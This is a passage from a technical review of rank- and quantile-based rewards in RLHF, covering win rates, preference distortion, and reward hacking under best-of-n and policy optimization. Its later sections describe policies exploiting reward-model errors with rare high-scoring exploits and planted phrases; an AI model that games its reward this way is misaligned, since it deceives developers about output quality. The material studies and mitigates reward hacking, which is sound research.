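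Whitfill and Slocum measured stakes directly by asking five labellers how much they would pay to replace one response with the other, for more than 25,000 pairs. The labellers reported that this took 6 to 10 percent longer than only choosing between the responses. In a small test, labellers also chose between two models that differed on only three prompts. Training on the stated amounts favoured the model they preferred in 90 percent of 401 cases, compared with 83 percent for training on choices alone.

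### Absolute standards

Yang and colleagues warn that ranking a response only against its own group can reward the best of a bad set. Ranking against a fixed reference policy has the same weakness. If most of the policy's answers to a dangerous request are harmful, a slightly less harmful answer can receive a quantile of 0.9.

Ordinary reward model scores don't provide an absolute standard, because they include an arbitrary constant for each prompt. Discarding magnitudes does lose such a standard when score levels have a fixed meaning, such as the share of tests a program passes or a grade from 1 to 10. The threshold method of Patel and colleagues keeps some of this meaning by giving higher thresholds more weight. When the same share of the group passes, reaching a grade of 9 counts 1.7 times as much as reaching a grade of 3.

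A developer can also choose a reference response that meets the standard. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to be harmless, they compared its responses with variations of "I can't answer that". A response that scores higher than a polite refusal is probably harmless, no matter how badly the reference policy behaves.

### Correct answers, incorrect answers and ties

When a program marks answers as correct or incorrect, what the quantile loses depends on how the developer counts ties. As the programming example in the first section showed, half-ties put a correct answer 1/2 above an incorrect one on every problem, so nothing that matters is lost. Under the "no higher than" rule, the gap is only p, the share of reference answers that are correct.

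Under the "no higher than" rule, an extra point of raw score raises the calibrated reward nine times as much on a problem that the reference policy solves 90 percent of the time as on one it solves 10 percent of the time. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(9), or about 8,100, on the easy problem and by exp(1), or about 2.7, on the hard one. If ties count as half, the factor is exp(5), or about 148, on both problems.

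If all the reference answers are wrong, correct and incorrect answers both get a quantile of 1, so the model's first correct answer gets no more reward than a wrong one. When a model has a 5 percent chance of answering correctly, 16 stored reference answers will all be wrong 44 percent of the time.

Ranking responses within a group also requires a rule for ties. One baseline in *RankBuffer* (2026) gives tied responses the best rank they occupy, as in 1, 1, 3, and then maps the ranks to values between −1 and 1. In a group of eight answers marked only as correct or incorrect, this rule would separate correct from incorrect answers by 0.29 if one is correct and by 2 if seven are. Giving tied responses their average rank would separate them by 1.14 in both cases.

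### The argument for win rate

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that win rate is the only evaluation that preference data justify. They set two requirements. When there is one prompt and each model has only one possible response, the evaluation must rise with the probability that judges prefer the model's response to its opponent's. In all other cases, it must average over prompts, responses and opponents according to how often each occurs. They prove that any evaluation meeting both requirements has the form

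average of h( P(y preferred to y′) )

where y comes from the model, y′ comes from the opponent, and h is any strictly increasing function. If h is the identity, this is the ordinary win rate.

As in the family of objectives that includes IPO, the average reward model score corresponds to h(p) = log(p/(1 − p)), but only if the Bradley-Terry formula holds. This is a strong assumption. If judges prefer A to B 60 percent of the time and B to C 70 percent of the time, the formula implies that they prefer A to C 77.8 percent of the time, which may not match the data.

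The quantile reward u meets the requirements because it is an average over opponents' responses. Log u does not, because the log is taken after averaging, so its value against a mixture of two opponents is not the average of its values against each.

This is consistent with Whitfill and Slocum. Zhang and Ranganath require every prompt to count in proportion to its frequency, and they apply the same h to all prompts. If stakes differ between prompts, the win rate may be the best measure that comparisons can support and still be the wrong goal, so Whitfill and Slocum propose collecting different data.

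### Win rate and average welfare

Comparisons can also hide how strongly different people feel. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the resulting harm in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. Each user in their model assigns every response a utility between 0 and 1 and prefers x to y with probability σ(s · (utility of x − utility of y)). The constant s determines how reliably users choose the response they like better. The distortion of a training method is the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves.

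Suppose s = 5 and 19.9 percent of users assign a utility of 1 to response a and 0 to every other response. The remaining 80.1 percent assign 0 to a and 0.1 to every other response. The minority almost always chooses a, and the majority chooses it 38 percent of the time, so a wins half of its comparisons. Comparisons between the other responses are also even. The data therefore don't distinguish a from the other responses, yet its average utility is 0.199, compared with 0.080 for each of the others.

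When each user supplies only one comparison and there are many possible responses, Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) · (1 + exp(−s)) / (1 − exp(−s))

The bound grows with s, from 1.08 at s = 1 to 2.53 at s = 5, because very consistent choices reveal less about how strongly users feel.

Using reward model scores instead of win rates can increase distortion. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) trains a policy to win at least half of its comparisons against any other policy within the same KL limit, and achieves the lowest possible distortion. Ordinary RLHF has a distortion of at least about s when s is large, even without a KL limit. With a KL limit, its distortion can grow exponentially in s.

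Quantile rewards don't inherit NLHF's guarantee, because they compare responses with a fixed reference policy rather than the strongest possible opponent. They also keep the reward model's ranking of responses. In the example Gölz and colleagues use to show exponential distortion, the fitted scores put two responses in the wrong order, so converting them to quantiles would not help.

These are worst cases, and the only measurement on human ratings is small. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, then measured welfare on held-out ratings. For the worst-served group, NLHF had an average distortion of 1.28, which means the best fixed mix of coffees for that group would have given it 28 percent more utility. A method that chose coffees based on each person's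 groups reduced this to 1.08. Much of the loss therefore came from serving everyone the same mix, which better scores alone would not fix.

### Soft win rates

A developer can keep some of the distances by replacing each win or loss with a Bradley-Terry preference probability and averaging over M reference responses:

soft win rate = (1/M) · Σ σ( r(x, y) − r(x, yᵢ) )

In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) call this reward Preference as Reward (PAR). They use ten reference responses by default but found that one was enough for good performance.

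On prompt B from the first section, responses scoring 3.4 and 8.9 had the same quantile, but their soft win rates are 0.45 and 0.89. The soft win rate also favours policy A over policy B in the disaster example, though only by 0.529 to 0.520. Raising a score from 0.6 to 0.8 increases the preference probability only slightly, while a disastrous response loses almost every comparison outright. But a score of −50 still lowers the soft win rate no more than a score of −10.

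Adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores leaves the soft win rate unchanged, but doubling them changes it, and multiplying them by larger and larger numbers brings it closer to the ordinary quantile. The soft win rates of reference responses are not uniformly distributed, so the normalizing constant again differs between prompts and QRPO's exact formula no longer applies.

Wang and colleagues preserve more of the differences between bad responses by using the reward log σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the score of a response that is good enough. For helpfulness, they set r_ref to the 85th percentile of the reference scores, estimated from 64 samples. The reward is nearly linear in r far below r_ref and nearly flat far above it. In the disaster example, policy A gets −0.82 and policy B gets −5.7, and a worse disaster would lower B's reward further. This sensitivity also lets one mistaken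 low score dominate an average.

### Experiments that compare ranks with magnitudes

Zhang and Ranganath trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with three choices of h: the logarithm, the identity (a soft win rate), and log(p/(1 − p)), which with a reward model amounts to training on raw scores. They obtained preference probabilities from a reward model, from a pairwise judge that made errors, or from the judge that had labelled the data and also evaluated the results. The table shows each method's best win rate against the starting model across four values of β:

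| Dataset and source of preferences | Logarithm | Soft win rate | log(p/(1 − p)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic dialogues, reward model | 49.5% | 69.9% | 70.5% |
| Anthropic dialogues, imperfect judge | 67.0% | 69.9% | 69.2% |
| Anthropic dialogues, labelling judge | 52.7% | 68.4% | 55.1% |
| OpenAssistant, reward model | 63.1% | 62.0% | 66.7% |
| OpenAssistant, imperfect judge | 62.0% | 64.9% | 65.1% |
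| OpenAssistant, labelling judge | 60.2% | 66.7% | 53.7% |

No choice of h was best in every setting. The soft win rate did much better with the labelling judge, perhaps because log(p/(1 − p)) becomes extreme when a judge is nearly certain. With a reward model, raw scores did slightly better. The results also varied erratically with β. The training loss predicted the final win rate better than the choice of h did, so whether PPO optimized the objective successfully seems to have mattered more than which objective it was.

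Whitfill and Slocum compared magnitudes with order more directly. They treated one reward model's scores as the truth and trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on the same response pairs in two ways. DPO used only which response scored higher, while a squared-error version used the size of the difference. The squared-error version improved the average score over the starting model by 50 percent more than DPO did. It did better after 2,000 steps than DPO did after more than 14,000, and its advantage was greatest on pairs with large score gaps. This setup favours magnitudes because the training scores were assumed to be correct and also served as the test. The difference in loss functions may also explain part of the gain.

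The advantage was smaller in a further run on the payments, where the gaps came from people. The two models favoured the better response about equally often, 51.6 percent of the time with payments and 51.1 percent with DPO. When Whitfill and Slocum weighted each pair by what the labeller would pay, the payment-trained model led by 56.7 to 52.8 percent. On pairs that differed only in style, it scored 55.6 percent against DPO's 66.7 percent, as expected from a method that gives more weight to important differences.

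With learned scores and a separate judge, however, Choi and colleagues and Niu and colleagues both obtained modest gains from ranks, and larger training steps could explain only part of those gains. Magnitudes therefore seem worth keeping when people supply them or a program measures them, while dropping a reward model's estimated gaps does little harm on the tasks tested so far. None of these experiments included rare disasters, where the choice should matter most, and none compared hard quantiles with soft win rates using the same reward model and reference responses.

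## Whether ranks and quantiles resist reward hacking

Discarding the gaps between scores can also help, because the gaps may be wrong. Reward hacking, or overoptimization, happens when training keeps raising the reward model's score while the quality that the score should measure stalls or falls. It begins with responses that the reward model overrates, which can happen in two ways.

Converting scores to ranks removes the effect of errors of scale but not errors of order. In the earlier group of eight responses, seven score between 1.0 and 1.6 and the eighth scores 9.0. If an accurate reward model would have given the eighth response 1.7, it is still the best of the group and only the size of its lead is wrong. This is an error of scale, and ranking removes its effect. If the accurate score would have been 0.5, the error is one of order, because the worst response ranks first and stays first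 after the conversion.

### What the cap on rewards is worth

With raw scores and β = 1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a response scoring 9.0 against one scoring 1.5 by exp(7.5), about 1,800. Quantile rewards limit this factor to at most e, about 2.7, however wrong the score is.

Much of this difference comes from the choice of β. At β = 1, training on quantiles hardly changes the model, with a KL divergence from the reference policy of only 0.04 and a win rate of 58 percent. A developer who uses quantiles would choose a smaller β, and at β = 0.1 the cap on the odds is exp(10), or about 22,000. A fair comparison should therefore match the two rewards on KL divergence rather than β.

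Suppose the reference scores to a prompt follow a normal curve, and each policy has a KL divergence of 0.636, the value for best-of-4 sampling. The table shows how many times as likely each optimal policy makes a response near the top:

| Reward | Quantile 0.99 | Quantile 0.999 | Quantile 0.99999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 7.3 | 17 | 65 |
| u | 4.7 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| log u | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

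The cap on ranks still matters at equal KL divergence, most of all for the rarest responses. If a reward model's worst mistakes are one-in-100,000 responses with extreme scores, optimizing ranks keeps those responses much rarer than optimizing raw scores does.

### Heavy-tailed error

Ranks help far more when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning extreme values are much more common than under a normal curve. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat a score as the sum of true quality and an error. They prove that if the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

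For example, if the probability that a score exceeds t is 1/t² under the reference policy, a score exceeds 10,000 once in 100 million responses. A new policy that exceeds 10,000 once in 1,000 responses, and otherwise copies the reference policy, has an average score 20 points higher and a KL divergence of only 0.0105. A policy that instead exceeds one million once in 100,000 responses also gains 20 points, with a divergence of 0.00015.

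A KL penalty can't prevent this, because the same gain requires less divergence when the scores are more extreme. If the high scores come from errors, the policy's true quality is about the same as before, since nearly all its responses are unchanged. The paper's title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

Quantile rewards remove the incentive to produce rare responses with extreme scores. Scoring above 10,000 once in 1,000 responses raises the average quantile by only 0.0005, while the KL penalty at β = 0.1 subtracts 0.001. Kwa and colleagues note that any bounded reward prevents this failure. The bound has to apply to each response, as it does with quantiles. They show that bounding the average score instead leads to policies with almost no gain in quality.

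Another of their theorems concerns a developer who keeps only responses whose scores exceed a threshold, then raises that threshold further and further. If the error in the scores is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the remaining responses score highly because of their errors, and their average quality falls back to that of all responses. Converting scores to ranks doesn't prevent this, because the filter keeps the top fraction of the reference distribution and so depends only on the order of the scores.

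### A model with one exploit in a thousand

A small numerical model shows both effects. True quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model scores 999 of every 1,000 responses correctly. The remaining one is an exploit, and the reward model adds a random error between 100 and 1,100 points to its score. On average, exploits are no better or worse than other responses.

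Best-of-16 sampling returns an exploit 1.6 percent of the time, with an average quality of 1.74. The policy that maximizes raw score at the same KL divergence produces exploits 31 percent of the time, with an average quality of 0.01. Almost all of its divergence comes from making exploits more common. Multiplying the errors by a million would not change the best-of-16 results, so ranking has removed the errors of scale.

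The errors of order appear as n grows:

| n | KL divergence | Share of exploits | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.6% | 1.74 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 10% | 2.27 |
| 200 | 4.30 | 18% | 2.25 |
| 500 | 5.22 | 39% | 1.84 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 63% | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | more than 99.9% | about 0 |

Ranks slow the spread of a rare exploit but do not stop it. Best-of-n sampling makes any one response at most n times as likely, so exploits stay rare only while n is well below 1,000. Quality peaks between n = 100 and n = 200, then collapses, while the average quantile keeps rising towards 1.

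When errors are milder, using ranks instead of raw scores gives slightly lower quality. Suppose every response has an independent, normally distributed error with the same spread as quality, so that on average half of any rise in score reflects higher quality. At the KL divergence of best-of-16, training on raw scores raises average quality by 1.35 standard deviations, compared with 1.25 for best-of-16, which uses only ranks. Average quality doesn't fall with either method, however strong the optimization.

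To see which case is closer to real reward models, Kwa and colleagues examined two, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, the larger reward model's scores looked approximately normally distributed. An automated search for high-scoring sequences of tokens found one with a score of 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but the chat model was extremely unlikely to write it. If the chat model wrote it 1 percent of the time, the KL divergence would rise by about 13 and the average score by only 0.02.

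For these two models, a KL penalty may therefore already limit the damage from extreme scores. The evidence is indirect because it concerns the whole score rather than the error alone. Niu and colleagues, by contrast, consider outliers a common problem of Bradley-Terry reward models. Several of the theorems also assume that errors are independent of quality, which is unlikely to be true of real errors.

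### Overoptimization with best-of-n

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so it can be used to measure how much reward hacking remains when errors of scale have no effect. The classic measurements are from OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the large model's labels. They then optimized against the small models and measured true quality with the large one.

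For best-of-n, the gain in true quality followed

gain = d · (a − b·d), with d = √KL

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b, which is twice the distance, or four times the KL divergence. If quality peaked at best-of-16, for example, the gain would be gone by about n = 4,200.

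Better reward models delayed the decline. Larger models and those trained on more comparisons reached higher peaks, but models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Gao and colleagues also rescaled the scores after the experiments and noted that this could not affect best-of-n, which depends only on the order of the scores. The decline under best-of-n therefore came entirely from ranking responses in the wrong order. They point out that independent, normally distributed noise would never make quality fall, so some of the errors must have been of another kind.

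More recent theory starts from scores that are already quantiles. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, assume that reward model scores are uniformly distributed under the reference policy, which the quantile transform achieves. They then ask how average true quality changes with n. If r_true(u) is the average true quality of responses at quantile u, best-of-n achieves

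average true quality = ∫₀¹ r_true(u) · n·u^(n−1) du

Suppose true quality equals the reward quantile u up to 0.95 and is zero above it, because the top 5 percent of responses are exploits. The expected true quality of the highest-scoring of n responses is then n/(n + 1) · 0.95^(n+1). This equals 0.45 for a single response, 0.62 for best-of-4 and 0.39 for best-of-16. Best-of-16 is therefore worse than a single response, even though every quantile is computed exactly.

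This curve can turn more than once, although Khalaf and colleagues state that it turns at most once for any bounded true reward. Suppose true quality equals the quantile u up to u = 0.9, is 0 from there to 0.999, and is 1 above that. Average quality then rises from 0.41 at n = 1 to 0.50 at n = 3, falls to 0.05 at n = 40 and approaches 1 at n = 10,000. Their claim does hold for best-of-n if true quality changes direction at most once as u rises. Under the same condition, it also holds for the optimal policy for a reward of u as β falls, so training on quantiles can overoptimize in the same way.

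Their experiments with trained reward models showed the same pattern. They used AlpacaRM as the true reward and trained Pythia reward models with 44 million parameters on its preferences, reversing a quarter of the labels in some runs. They scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, true quality rose with n and then fell. In others, the small reward model was wrong from the start, and the reference policy itself was the best choice.

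These reward models were tiny, but larger ones can also fail. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* tested four existing reward models on problems with known answers, selecting from 8,192 responses by the small language model Phi-3-Mini. The table shows the percentage lift in accuracy over a single response:

| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU (mathematics and chemistry) | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 | −5.6 | +3.3 |
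| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | +4.1 | +7.6 | +15.4 |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | +12.1 | +25.4 | +41.7 |
| ArmoRM, 7 billion | +13.1 | +16.2 | +21.7 |

All four rows use ranks alone, so the differences come from how well each reward model orders the responses. The loss on MMLU is uncertain because the margin of error there is about 6 points, but the loss on GSM8K is clear.

The same paper proves an upper bound on how far best-of-n falls short of a good comparison policy. One part of the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n, because more draws make a good response more likely to appear. The other part is √(n · ε²), where ε² is the reward model's average squared error on reference responses. With ε = 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, this part is 0.2 at n = 16 and 0.5 at n = 100, ignoring constants. The paper also constructs cases in which the loss grows at this rate. An error that is small on average can be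 concentrated in rare responses, which are more likely to be drawn when n is large.

### BOND's conjecture

Sessa and colleagues conjecture that the reward in BOND, the log of the quantile, is more robust to reward hacking than the reward in ordinary RLHF. Their reasons are that it doesn't depend on the scale of the scores and that the logarithm rewards avoiding bad responses more than producing excellent ones.

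The first reason holds for errors of scale. The second offers only a little protection against exploits, because they rank at the top, where log u raises probabilities only slightly less than u does.

The main experiments did not test the conjecture, because they measured J-BOND's advantage over REINFORCE with the same reward model used for training. A policy that exploited that reward model would score well too. J-BOND also scored higher on science and mathematics benchmarks, which do not depend on the reward model, but these mostly measure whether the policy kept its existing abilities.

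The moving anchor also weakens the protection of a bounded reward. In the model that starts with one exploit per 1,000 responses, exploits would make up 64 percent of responses after ten perfect rounds of best-of-2 training.

### The test with planted phrases

An experiment by Balashankar and colleagues seems to show more. They began the preferred responses in their training data with a set phrase, "Sorry, I can't help you with that" for harmlessness and "Sure" for helpfulness. A reward model trained on these data can learn to reward the phrase instead of the content. In the test data, they added the phrase to the rejected responses instead. Calibrated reward models were more accurate on this test than uncalibrated ones, which the paper presents as evidence that calibration reduces reward hacking.

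The quantile transform alone probably cannot explain the result. Accuracy here means choosing the preferred response of a pair. Both responses answer the same prompt, and within a prompt the transform can create ties but never reverse the order of two responses.

Ties could account for a small gain in accuracy. Suppose the raw scores order 30 percent of the test pairs correctly, and estimating quantiles from 100 reference responses turns a random 10 percent of all pairs into ties. If a tie counts as half correct, accuracy rises to 32 percent, although the reward model is no better at identifying good responses. The same ties would lower accuracy if it started above 50 percent.

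Another possible explanation is that the calibrated reward model was a separate network. Balashankar and colleagues describe training both "uncalibrated and calibrated reward models" on the preference data, although elsewhere they present calibration as a calculation on existing scores. A network trained to predict quantiles might see many reference responses without the planted phrase and so rely on the phrase less. The gain would then come from the additional data or the different loss. They do not discuss this possibility.

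A simple check would be to compute one fixed reward model's accuracy before and after the transform. The two figures have to be identical, apart from ties. The experiment also doesn't train a policy on the reward model. If reference responses rarely begin with the planted phrase, a policy that learned to use it could get quantiles near 1 on almost every prompt.

### Ranked and raw rewards compared by true quality

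To test directly whether quantiles protect against reward hacking, researchers could train the same model twice with the same algorithm, once on raw scores and once on quantiles. They would continue both runs until quality fell, then plot an independent measure of quality against KL divergence.

Balashankar and colleagues come closest to testing this. They compared PPO on calibrated and raw scores for helpfulness, and calibration gave a higher average judge score at a given KL divergence as well as a higher win rate, so the advantage did not depend on measuring by win rate. But the judge shared its training data with the reward model, so reward hacking could also raise the judge's scores.

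Keeping the algorithm the same is important. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, and they advise against using KL divergence to compare how strongly different algorithms optimize. Some changes to a model also raise the divergence without affecting the reward. These problems further weaken the comparison between J-BOND and REINFORCE.

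Their data also allow a rough comparison between ranks and raw scores, because best-of-n used only the order of the scores while PPO used the scores themselves. When they plotted true quality against the small reward model's score, the two curves were similar, but PPO's peak was higher. The algorithms differ too much for this to be evidence against ranks, but it isn't evidence that ranks protect against reward hacking either.

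Other evidence is weaker. Choi and colleagues did not measure GOPO's reported gains at equal KL divergence. QRPO avoided a bias towards long answers, but so did REBEL, which uses raw scores. Pronesti and colleagues saw a smaller loss of accuracy with ranks, but this may come from putting correct answers first. It is therefore unclear how much ranks protect against reward hacking in practice, beyond limiting the effect of extreme scores.

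### Limiting n and stopping early

Since errors of order remain, a developer who uses ranks still has to limit how far training goes. How far is safe depends on how much the reward model knows. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit from the number M of comparisons in its training data. In their model, the true quality of each response is an independent draw from a normal curve with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. The average gain in quality then satisfies

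gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min( KL, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

The KL part of the bound holds because moving the mean of a normal distribution by g standard deviations requires a KL divergence of at least g²/2. The other part holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the data contain no information about any others. About 2pM of those 2M responses are relevant to the prompt, and the best of that many normal draws lies roughly √(2 log(2pM)) standard deviations above the mean.

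The bound applies to every policy that learns from the comparisons, however it uses them, so converting scores to ranks can't raise the bound. Once the KL divergence exceeds roughly log(2pM), further optimization adds risk without raising the possible gain.

With p = 0.001, increasing the data from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the useful KL divergence from about 4.1 to 6.4 and the largest possible gain by 25 percent. Aouad and colleagues tested the square-root law by using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true quality and training reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on its preferences. The law explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in their results and fitted both best-of-n and policies tilted towards high scores.

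The formula gives the rate at which the limit grows, but real values of p and σ are unknown, so a developer still has to find the stopping point by measurement. HedgeTune, an algorithm by Khalaf and colleagues, does this for best-of-n. It takes a sample of responses with both reward model scores and true scores, converts the reward model scores to quantiles, and looks for the n at which

∫₀¹ r_true(u) · (1 + n·log u) · u^(n−1) du = 0

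The left side is the rate at which average true quality changes with n. In the example where the top 5 percent of responses are worthless, this rate reaches zero at n = 3.9, so the developer would choose best-of-4. The true scores can come from a stronger judge that is too expensive to use all the time. If quality can change direction more than once, the equation may have several solutions, so the developer should plot the whole curve.

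Soft best-of-n, which picks among the n responses at random but favours high scores, can reduce the damage without reducing n. In one test, Khalaf and colleagues made the reward model's order wrong only for the top 5 percent of 60,000 responses to a single prompt. From about n = 50, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen temperature selected responses with 10 percent higher true quality than ordinary best-of-n did. The best temperature favours high scores just strongly enough that the quantile and true quality are no longer correlated among the selected responses.

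During training, stopping early or using a larger β is the equivalent of limiting n. Gao and colleagues found that the two had much the same effect with PPO on raw scores. True quality depended only on the KL divergence reached, not on the strength of the penalty, although they caution that this may depend on other training settings. With stored reference responses, saturation also slows optimization. Moving anchors and ranks within a group don't slow it in this way, so the developer needs an outside measure of quality to know when to stop.

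*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* proposes a selection rule that doesn't get steadily worse as n grows. Responses scoring below a cut-off get zero probability, and the rest get a probability proportional to how far they score above it. This probability rises much more slowly at high scores than an exponential would, so no single response can dominate. With the weakest reward model on GSM8K, the rule turned the loss of 5.6 percent into a gain of 0.9 percent, but with the two strongest it did slightly worse than best-of-n. The rule uses the distances between scores, which ranks discard. A developer could apply it to quantiles instead, but the paper's guarantee assumes that the scores approximate true quality in size as well as order.

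### Combining several reward models

An ensemble, which combines several reward models, can correct errors in how responses are ranked if the models make different mistakes. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies of ensembles. In one, Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

Quantiles make it easier to combine reward models. If one model's scores range from −2 to −1 and another's from 3 to 9, the second dominates an average of raw scores. Quantiles put both on the same scale, so a developer can average them or take the lower of the two. Taking the lower gives 0.4 to a response at quantile 0.99 under one model and 0.4 under the other. The lower of two quantiles is no longer uniformly distributed under the reference policy, so a developer needs to rank the combined values again before using a method that relies on uniformity, such as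 QRPO.

Suppose one response in 1,000 exploits a reward model, and a second reward model has exploits that are just as common but independent of the first's. Only one response in a million exploits both. If the reward is the lower of a response's two quantiles, best-of-1,000 returns such a response about 0.1 percent of the time. With a single reward model, it returns an exploit 63 percent of the time. Two reward models trained on the same comparisons are unlikely to be this independent, and a response that exploits a mistake they share still has a high quantile under both.
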